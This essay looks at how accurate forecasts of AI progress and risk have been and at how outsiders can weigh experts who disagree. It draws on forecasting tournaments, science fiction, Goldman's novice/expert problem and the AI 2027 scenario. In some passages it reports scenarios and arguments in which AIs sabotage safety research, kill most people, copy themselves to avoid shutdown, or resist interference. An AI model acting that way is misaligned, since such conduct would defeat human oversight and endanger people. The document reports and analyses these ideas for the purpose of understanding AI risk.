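The survey's respondents predicted scores that were too high on one of the five tests, too low on two and very close on the other two. Their FrontierMath forecast was less bold than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record on that test from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

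The forecasters did worse on questions outside the laboratory. Their error on revenue came partly from an out-of-date starting figure. But even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. Extending a trend, which had worked so well in the tournament, would have failed here. The forecasters also greatly overestimated how many Americans would be worried about technology.

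Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did. Many had argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI's reviewer knows, that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. They overlooked that a model could also be rated "high" for giving useful help to people with only basic training.

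### The panel's forecasts meet 2026

The panel that produced the 2% and 10% estimates of AI catastrophe has also made forecasts that can already be checked. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what the best model would score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

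The apparent five-year error is based on a section with only 15 problems, each worth almost seven points. A commenter on the post worked out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The experts' predictions were clearly too low, but the test is too small to show by how much.

In April and May 2026 the panel turned to a measure called the time horizon. To calculate it, METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks and records how long human specialists need for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which a curve fitted to the results predicts an 80% success rate. A three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for three hours, and it doesn't directly measure performance in jobs other than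 software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days, the record had risen by about five-sixths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

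These numbers are rough, and the gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours means very little. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, with a margin running from 27 to 170. The experts' figure was also a median for the end of December, and a forecaster who expects 3.4 hours by then should not be astonished by 3.1 in May. But to expect both figures, the forecaster would have to foresee a leap followed by a long pause, and there has been little sign of a pause. In November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

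### What one success says about a 60% forecast

In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. People had solved only one of these seven mathematics problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

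On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which would ordinarily count as substantial help.

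The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic. AI may have met the panel's condition earlier. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) mentions that in September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is also on the list.

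The event happened about 14 years before the deadline. An expert who said 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. One who said 81% gets 0.04, and one who said 30% gets 0.49. This result is only modest evidence that the 81% group are better forecasters, because it was just 2.7 times as probable on their figure as on the 30% figure. It also doesn't show whether 60% was the right number, because testing calibration takes dozens of unrelated forecasts.

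The date of the success is more informative than the fact that it happened. If the yearly chance is constant, a 60% chance over 15 years works out to about 6% a year, so a success within little more than a year was a real surprise on that assumption. Most of the experts probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, which would make the early success even more surprising.

Scoring the panel's long-range questions now, however, would make even perfect forecasts look too slow. In 2026, a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can have resolved only as "yes", because it can't resolve as "no" until 2040. Lehmann described the same problem for earthquakes.

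Questions with short deadlines give better evidence of bias, because they reveal both forecasts that were too high and forecasts that were too low. On these questions, too, the specialists surveyed by the institute mostly underestimated what AI can do, in 2022, 2025 and 2026. It would be sensible to adjust their next forecast of a test score upwards, but not too far, since the AI Digest group was wrong less often.

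### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people have always been hopeless at predicting the distant future. To test this he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom fans call the Big Three of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining people and not for having been right. (The precaution isn't perfect. A writer whose technology soon looked ridiculous may have had less chance of becoming a classic.)

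Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Workers marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and rated how far it departed from what people expected at the time. When a prediction had no date, Arb usually assigned it the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky then looked at the predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead.

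| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, out of all | Difficult predictions right, leaving out the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky thinks this is a respectable result. A hit rate near 50% is more impressive for these predictions than for coin tosses, because most specific claims about life 50 years ahead have far less than a 50% chance of coming true. In 1964 Asimov said that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw people doing business from Bali as easily as from London. In 1949 he also predicted that robot explorers would be "dotted all over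 Mars" by about 1983. Karnofsky finds little to admire in the record of Heinlein, who got one difficult prediction right and 16 wrong.

A stricter grader could find the same data much less impressive. Counting every ambiguous claim and near miss against the writer, as in the fifth column of figures, lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%. Some of the correct predictions were also easy to make. Heinlein gets credit for saying there would be no time travel. He wrote that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that medicine would conquer it, so one of the two was bound to be right. Arb counted as correct a statement that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, though it is hard to see what could have made that wrong. It first accepted Heinlein's claim that a continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft, then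 changed the mark after a reader objected.

Scores depend a good deal on who assigns them. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and mark the predictions in one Asimov article. On the ten predictions that matched Arb's list, the model gave the same mark as Arb seven times, even after Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring its harsher marks closer to Arb's. Spicer adds that a Brier score would be inappropriate because the writers gave no probabilities. We can therefore say roughly how often the writers were right, but not whether they knew when to be confident.

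Professional futurists have not obviously done better. Karnofsky cites a 2002 paper that judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a celebrated book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as having been 90–95% confident in their forecasts. If they meant 95%, their average Brier score was about 0.50, twice as bad as saying 50% each time. As Karnofsky points out, a person can have interesting ideas about the future that come true fairly often and still be wildly overconfident about them. He also claims that modern AI forecasts deserve more trust because people put far more work into them, which is plausible but can't be tested with Arb's data.

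None of these figures measures whether science fiction comes true, because Arb deliberately left out the writers' stories. Clarke's 47% covers only his essays and interviews, so it doesn't count fictional inventions such as HAL 9000.

Nobody seems to have scored science fiction plots in the same systematic way, and it would be difficult. In Scientific American's *Science Fiction*, a writer recalls publishing a story about a secret centre that spreads falsehoods online, long before the panic over fake news. He says he foresaw nothing. The story was a parody, and he thinks most of the genre's successful predictions are also accidents. His best-known example is Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), in which three men leave Florida on an American mission. People who cite it as a prediction tend to leave out that the men travel in a shell fired from a giant cannon, which would have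 crushed them at launch.

### Wells, Rutherford and Szilard

The strongest case for science fiction writers as predictors comes from nuclear physics. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which a scientist learns in 1933 how to release the energy of the atom. Atomic engines come into use in 1953, and in 1956 a world war destroys the great cities with what he called "atomic bombs". Wells was close on some of the dates. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie discovered artificial radioactivity at the start of 1934, and a Soviet reactor first sent power to a grid in 1954.

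On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London, which annoyed him. Within weeks, by his own account, he had worked out that a nuclear chain reaction could prove Rutherford wrong.

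Rutherford was thinking of experiments that fired protons at atoms. Protons and atomic nuclei both carry a positive charge, so they repel each other. Most of the shots missed, and the apparatus used far more energy than the few hits released. He was right about that method. Szilard thought instead of the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before in Rutherford's own laboratory. It has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one split would cause two more, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ atoms would have split, the number in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know which element would work. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits, and less than seven years later an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

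Wells drew on the work of another expert for the novel that had apparently beaten the leading expert by two decades. He dedicated the book to *The Interpretation of Radium*, by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity. Soddy had already made the prediction in 1904, when he told an audience of military engineers that whoever unlocked the energy in atoms would possess a weapon that could destroy the Earth.

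Szilard was also an expert, and in his recollections he did not credit Wells with the physics. He read the novel in 1932 and took it for fiction, and it did not make him wonder whether such things could happen. He based his estimate of how likely a chain reaction was on the physics of the neutron. But once he had the idea, he said, he knew from Wells what it would mean, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

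The anecdote also leaves out the stories that never came true. Wells wrote about invading Martians, an invisible man and a substance that blocks gravity. Suppose novelists invented 200 new weapons, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming real. The chance that at least one becomes real is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. We should therefore expect a famous successful prediction even if no writer had special foresight, because later generations will remember whichever one came true.

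In *Anticipations* (1901), a non-fiction book of forecasts, Wells wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocate its crew and sink. In September 1914, months after he published a novel about atomic bombs, one German submarine sank three British cruisers in little more than an hour.

A second nuclear example, Cleve Cartmill's story outlining an atomic bomb, is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds. After *Astounding Science Fiction* published the story early in 1944, a federal agent visited the magazine's offices. But physicists had been working to build a real bomb for years by then, and journals had discussed uranium fission openly until 1940. Cartmill had read widely, but he was not ahead of the specialists. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated in 1940 that a bomb small enough for an aircraft was possible, and had told the government.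 Their correct prediction is cited far less often than Rutherford's mistaken one.

### Predicting a machine and predicting the harm

Most of these successful predictions were about what a technology would be able to do. Wells correctly predicted the atomic bomb, but the atomic war he described has not happened so far. Two cities suffered atomic attack in 1945, and none has since, although several countries have had the means to fight such a war for decades. People can know that a weapon is possible without knowing who will build it, who will fear it, or how those who fear it will respond.

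The scientific record also doesn't show how well anyone can predict whether AI will kill people. The settled AI questions in the 2022 tournament concerned test scores and other signs of progress. Its questions about biological and nuclear weapons did touch on harm, but forecasters can score well on rare disasters over three years by giving them low probabilities. The AI Digest survey came closest with its question on weapons, but that question measured how much help a model could give, not whether anyone had used that help.

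Forecasts of harm are also harder to score, because people react to them. In December 1960 C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a physicist, told American scientists that if the nuclear arms race continued without an agreement on testing, China and several other states would have bombs within six years. Within ten, he said, some of those bombs would go off. He called this "not a risk but a certainty". China tested its first bomb in 1964, and no country used one in war. But in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, so Snow's defenders can say his condition was never met.

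## How an outsider can choose between experts who disagree

Accuracy scores do little to show whether to believe the experts who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20% or those who put it at 0.12%. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studies this kind of choice in general. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other on a subject she can't judge for herself, and who has no time to learn it before making up her mind. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

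1. the arguments the two experts give
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what qualified people think of their competence, including any degrees and posts they hold
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

"Expert" has two senses. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence on a question and how prominent researchers interpret it. In the strong sense, an expert also tends to get the answer right. Many people are experts on AI catastrophe in the weak sense, but nobody can yet show that they are an expert in the strong sense.

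### What eight weeks of argument changed

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can check it, and exoteric if anyone can. Most of the steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so a novice can rarely follow it to the end. But she can still watch the experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Speed and polish are much poorer signs, because coaching can produce both.

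The estimates of 20% and 0.12% come from a long debate of this kind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view.

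| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but this modest shift towards the sceptics may not all be due to the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected.

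Each side could list the other's best arguments afterwards, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them. The definition of catastrophe explains only part of it. The question covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so a disaster with many survivors might not count. But when the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' median estimates were still 1% and 32%.

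Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and tested 33. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

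The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They disagreed much more about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

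The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The sceptics said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned group said many things would have to go right for it to survive. Both groups were splitting a claim into stages, and a novice can see that the result depends on which outcome each group treats as the default.

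*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to settle a disputed question herself, because experts' training gives them a large advantage. This is true of questions about how to train a model, but less true of the choice between these two precedents, which involves history and politics as much as computer science.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary sided with the sceptics, arguing that if a long argument fails to move a group of smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. Another reader had suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. Neither point is decisive. The organisers had recruited sceptics who already put the risk of extinction below 1%, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for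 the project, had recommended many of the concerned participants. Because the participants were chosen from the two ends of the debate, the gap between the groups doesn't show how widely experts in general disagree.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's position

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, share the concerned group's view that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of that transformation to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a way to reform them. They want a broad set of defences, and say the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

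They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research and have started to test it by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and those where it is not. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with this, since a computer could check every line.

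The concerned participants in the 2023 debate argued that alignment had made little progress despite the efforts of many competent people. They also thought that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist interference, and that companies had strong incentives to hurry. On this view, slow institutions offer little protection from a machine much more capable than the people who run those institutions.

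The disagreement is partly about what AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, which is the starting point for the concerned group's comparison with extinct mammals. Field found a similar divide between experts who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People probably would like that, but their preference has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

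An outsider can at least watch for some of the evidence. If expert reviewers start to accept papers that AI agents wrote unaided, Kapoor and his colleagues will have been wrong about how long the chasm would last, though they could still be right about hospitals and governments. Their essay gives no probability of catastrophe, so a reader can accept it without accepting the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

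### Why a hundred experts can count as one

Counting experts seems an obvious way to break a tie. Goldman explains why it can fail with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let H be the claim that AI poses a serious danger, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert does too. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

[P(X|H) / P(X|not H)] × [P(Y|X and H) / P(Y|X and not H)]

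The first bracket measures what the first expert's belief adds, and the second measures what the other expert's belief adds to that. If the second expert is a follower, he will certainly agree whether or not H is true, so the second bracket is 1/1. It is also 1 if he agrees only 80% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether or not H is true.

Suppose an outsider thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true, and each expert is three times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Learning that one expert believes it raises her estimate to about 14%, and learning that a second expert reached the same view independently raises it to about 32%. If the second expert just believes whatever the first one does, her estimate should stay at 14%, even if another 98 experts also follow the first.

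Most experts are neither followers nor fully independent. If the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, then averaging n experts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1 it is only about 9.

An expert who learns of an idea from someone else can still add evidence by doing her own experiment, or by looking for flaws in the other person's reasons and finding none. The novice therefore needs to know how each expert came to agree. Goldman doesn't think that creationists would deserve more trust than evolutionary biologists if they outnumbered them, partly because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders.

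Both sides of the AI debate have reason to worry that their members' opinions are not independent. Many safety researchers read the same books and apply to the same funders, and superforecasters belong to a small community of their own. In the 2023 debate, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only when they learn something new. Changing one's own mind in response would be sensible, but it would also mean that estimates within each group tend to move together.

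### Science fiction in the laboratory

If AI researchers got their idea of the danger from the same novels and films as everyone else, a worried researcher and a worried film-goer would partly be repeating the same source. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 practising AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found that literature plays a role in six areas: choosing a career, choosing a research topic, forming a community, communicating with the public, thinking about ethics, and imagining how technology and society might develop.

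A pilot study of 20 people suggests that stories have some influence on researchers' views. The influence of fiction on careers may matter most. If stories about powerful machines draw people into the field, unusually many researchers will find such machines plausible, whether they want to build them or dread them. But the study was small, and it did not measure whether reading fiction changed anyone's estimate of risk.

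In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that current debates about AI grow out of the science fiction of the 1990s. They point to Vernor Vinge, who used essays as well as novels to promote the idea of a coming "Singularity", a sudden transformation caused by superintelligent machines. They think it is a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate.

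Where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true. Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells, but he judged the chances of a chain reaction from physics. An outsider can likewise ask whether an AI researcher's reasons would hold up if nobody had written a novel about the same risk. Her estimate adds something to the story if they would, but not if she can only describe the plot.

### Qualifications and track records

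Degrees and prizes show that established experts approve of someone, but the value of that approval depends on whether those experts can judge the question at issue. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found little scientific support for the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many credentials. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can build and test a model. No institution awards a qualification for predicting whether such models will kill people, so on that question a novice can learn little from credentials except who has probably studied the subject.

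Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only specialists can judge (an esoteric claim) can become one that anyone can check (an exoteric claim). In 2000, only specialists could say whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and check. A novice who sees an astronomer get such predictions right repeatedly can trust the next one without understanding the calculation. Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked in the same way, and specialists have been slightly more accurate on them than superforecasters. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked in time to help anyone choose an adviser.

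### Who gains from what they say

Outsiders can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove dishonesty, because companies may have funded studies mainly of their more promising drugs. But it does make a manufacturer's praise for a drug weak evidence and its criticism unusually strong evidence.

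AI companies are harder to judge because they can gain by playing the risk down or by playing it up. Playing it down helps them avoid regulation and lawsuits, but when they warn that their product might overpower humanity, they also tell investors that it is powerful. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that the field's name was a marketing term, coined to win funding for a summer project in 1956, and that technologists who talk about thinking machines take advantage of their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

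Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes a case in which both motives could apply. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, but he wants governments to start with laws that require only transparency. The article argues that his own timetable leaves too little time for this gradual approach. A cynic would say the timetable impresses investors and light regulation costs Anthropic little. Amodei's stated reason for starting with light regulation is that heavier rules, written too early, could become "safety theater". Someone could hold both views honestly or out of self-interest, so the combination is little evidence of either motive.

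In November 2026 the dispute over Anthropic's motives became a public campaign. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It went online the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the statement soon had over 1,000 signatories. (Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so he is hardly a neutral witness.)

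The signatories include three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and Nobel laureates in economics and physics. These honours show exceptional ability, but mostly in other subjects. The number of names is also weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone signed the same text. The signatories' range of opinion is stronger evidence. Campaigners for a pause in AI development signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed it up, so a shared view of AI can't explain their agreement. They could still share an interest in weakening Anthropic, and some signatories run other AI companies.

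The statement also gives no probability of catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, signed it, and so did Thomas Dietterich, who complained about the "AI-doomer" perspective of the AI Impacts survey. A novice can learn more by checking the specific charges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of them, that Anthropic revised its safety policy in February and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The policy is public, so anyone can compare the versions. It is harder to judge whether the change made the world less safe. Anthropic has long argued that cautious companies should be among the leaders if powerful AI is coming anyway.

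Critics have stakes too, since campaign groups need donors and safety researchers need people to think their work matters. The reader who sided with the sceptics in the 2023 debate added that if safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Kapoor and his colleagues used their essay to launch a non-profit research organisation built around their position. These stakes don't show that any of them is wrong, and an outsider who dismissed every expert with a stake would have hardly any left to consult.

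### What insiders can say

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, though talking to METR was his job.

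An outsider can't tell who is right, because the messages are confidential and each side would probably defend itself in much the same way whatever had happened. The dispute matters more for how to interpret silence from staff. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Suppose a woman puts the chance of a serious hidden danger at a company at 5%, and hears no warning from its staff. If employees feel free to speak, she might expect silence 20% of the time when there is a danger and 90% of the time when there is none, so her estimate should fall to about 1%. If they fear for their jobs, she might expect silence 80% of the time when there is a danger and 95% when there is none, so her estimate should fall only to about 4%.

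Outside evaluators can partly make up for this. The researchers' letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow independent safety monitors inside the company. Six days of access were enough for METR to correct OpenAI's first explanation of the break-in, which shows why such monitoring is useful. But METR needed OpenAI's permission to enter, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

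### When to defer

Some philosophers doubt that novices should defer to experts at all. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts have much the same biases as everyone else and, under uncertainty, do little better than novices or chance. This claim is too broad, because the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did far better than the public. The philosopher Guerrero asks what to do when every available expert may be biased or have interests different from ours, which he suggests is usually the case.

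Deferring to experts is reasonable when they get regular feedback on similar questions, or when they reach the same answer through different reasoning and despite different interests. A novice should normally believe security specialists who say a model can break into a certain kind of computer, because they can test this directly. She should also give weight to agreement between opponents. The two sides of the 2023 debate were chosen because they disagreed, yet both thought highly capable AI was about 90% likely by 2100. Someone who had put the probability at 10% should raise that estimate substantially toward theirs.

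Estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100 don't meet these conditions, so an outsider does better to hold a wide range than to pick a favourite expert. That doesn't mean giving each side equal weight. Suppose she thinks the sceptics' 0.12% is nine times as likely to be the right figure as the concerned group's 20%. Her overall estimate is then

(0.9 × 0.12%) + (0.1 × 20%) ≈ 2.1%

Nearly all of her average comes from the side she thinks is probably wrong. For it to fall below 1%, she would have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics are right. But averaging is easy to abuse, because anyone can raise the result by adding a more alarming expert. She should give Yampolskiy's 99% only as much weight as his reasons justify, and treat an estimate of zero the same way.

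For some decisions, an outsider doesn't need to narrow the range of expert estimates. One sceptic in the 2023 debate wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying warranted the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. That is plausible for a measure that imposes little burden, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. But stopping all work on advanced AI would mean giving up large benefits, including possible medical ones, so the case for it could well depend on whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 20%.

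## Scenarios that forecasters write as fiction

Some forecasters describe the future of AI in a story with specific dates and invented companies and characters, instead of giving a single probability. These writers have relevant knowledge, so readers get an expert assessment and a plot at the same time. A reader who finishes more worried may not know whether the evidence or the storytelling persuaded her.

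The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland has one of the best records in competitive forecasting, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AIs that take over most programming early in 2027, and China steals a copy. The AIs speed up AI research so much that they far surpass people at every cognitive task within about a year. When staff see signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending it votes to carry on, and the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other it votes to slow down, and the company's AIs share their makers' goals.

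### From assumptions to a single path

The team wrote the story in chronological order, drafting the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Some details came from separate calculations, such as a forecast of computing power that went into the plot almost unchanged.

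On other questions, the forecasters had to pick one answer from many. Nobody knows what goals a future AI would have, so they listed several possibilities and used the one they thought most likely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that they gave that possibility a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Always choosing the likeliest event does not produce a realistic story, however. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who picks the most probable outcome every month will leave strange events out altogether, yet over three years the chance of at least one is

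1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

or about 67%. A writer who puts one in has to decide which, and any particular choice will be improbable. Lifland suspects that the team should have included more of them, although each would have given critics an easy target.

Planners in climate and energy usually list the main uncertainties first and build several futures from them, rather than describe a single path. CFG, a European think tank, did this for AI, starting with 25 factors. Even if each factor had only two settings, there would be about 34 million (2²⁵) combinations, so this method also leaves out nearly all possible futures.

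### What one date leaves out

When the team published the story, 2027 was their modal year, the single year they thought most likely. A modal year can differ from a median. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 47% over later years or never. Her modal year is 2027, but she sees an 80% chance that human-level AI will not arrive that year, and her median falls in 2029.

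Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by the time they finished. They kept the earlier date partly because, as Lifland explains, moving the whole plot would have taken a lot of work.

Many readers took 2027 as the forecast, partly because of the title, Lifland thinks. The team added a note to the website in November 2025 to explain what the date meant. A few weeks later they released a new model, and the *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the *Guardian* and other newspapers compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median from the new one, and presented Lifland's figures as Kokotajlo's. The authors' medians had moved later, but by less than the headlines suggested.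 The table gives their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The two main authors' forecasts were three years apart when they published a story that gives a single date. Their forecasts have moved earlier again since January 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

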